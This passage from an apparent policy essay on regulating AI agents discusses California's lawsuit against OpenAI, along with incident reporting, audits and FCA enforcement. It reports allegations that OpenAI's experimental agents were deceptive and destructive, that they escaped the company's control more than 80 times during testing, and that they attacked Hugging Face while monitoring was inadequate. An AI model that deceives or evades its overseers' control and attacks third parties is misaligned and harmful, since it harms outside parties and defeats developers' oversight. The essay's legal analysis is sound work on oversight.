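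Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its title page. One is California's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers or interferes with a whole community. Neither law was written for AI or depends on how much a company earns or how large a model it trains.

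According to the complaint, OpenAI knew its experimental models could be deceptive and destructive, but tested them without adequate safeguards or monitoring while telling the public its tests were secure. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He accuses it of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

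OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit seems to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

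These are allegations, and the court had had little chance to consider them by early December, because a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a lawsuit. Public nuisance cases can also take many years. A group of Californian counties and cities sued over lead paint in 2000, and the case ended in 2019 when three companies agreed to pay $305 million. If the OpenAI case takes as long, the agents involved could be many generations out of date before a final judgment.

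The legal basis avoids the problem of intent that hacking law raises. In the lead paint case, the court asked whether the companies knew about the hazard they were creating. Bonta could similarly argue that OpenAI knew its tests were dangerous, even if nobody there wanted the agents to attack anyone. That may be why the complaint stresses what OpenAI knew about its models.

The lawsuit gives some support to both approaches. General laws on business conduct reached a developer's internal testing, which a licence to give financial advice would never cover. But they did so only after an attack, and the attorney general still complains that he can't get the information he needs. Requiring the company to keep records and admit inspectors would have helped. The documents SB 53 requires a developer to publish could also help the state prove what the developer promised.

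### Results that would change the picture

Few of these cases involve AI agents, so they are better evidence about regulators than about the technology. They suggest that continuing supervision matters and that a company with no office or customers in the country is hard to punish. They don't yet show whether activity-based or entity-based rules would prevent more harm from agents, because no regulator has applied both to the same kind of agent for long enough.

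The OpenAI lawsuit could resolve part of the question before a final judgment. If the court decides that public nuisance law doesn't apply to a developer's own testing, general law will have a serious gap, and the argument for a statute aimed at developers will be much stronger. If the court orders OpenAI to isolate and monitor its agents, a special statute will be less important for changing behaviour and more important for uncovering problems early. A settlement could improve OpenAI's practices without clarifying what the law requires of other developers.

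Starting in 2027, California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If the first summary lists almost none, even though one developer admits to losing control of its agents more than 80 times, the definition of a reportable incident is probably too narrow. If it lists dozens that the public had never heard of, officials will have learned much more from the law than its critics expected.

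Once Illinois's audits begin in 2028, researchers may be able to repeat something like the study of bank examiners by comparing what a developer told California about its safeguards with what the Illinois auditor found in the same year. If auditors kept finding serious problems that developers' reports had left out, that would be strong evidence for inspection. If they found almost nothing new, disclosure might be enough, unless the auditors were as lenient as some state bank examiners.

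The FCA's first case against a company that offered an agent without the required permission would be the most informative event for activity-based rules. The FCA could publish when the agent launched, when the first complaint arrived, when the agent stopped and how much money customers got back. One case wouldn't be enough to judge the rules, but twenty might be, especially if half involved companies abroad. If the FCA stopped British companies within weeks but hardly ever stopped foreign ones, the main weakness would be its limited reach abroad, and rewriting the definition of advice wouldn't help. An identifier that linked each agent to a responsible person would make such cases easier to prove, but the FCA would still need a way to make that person pay.
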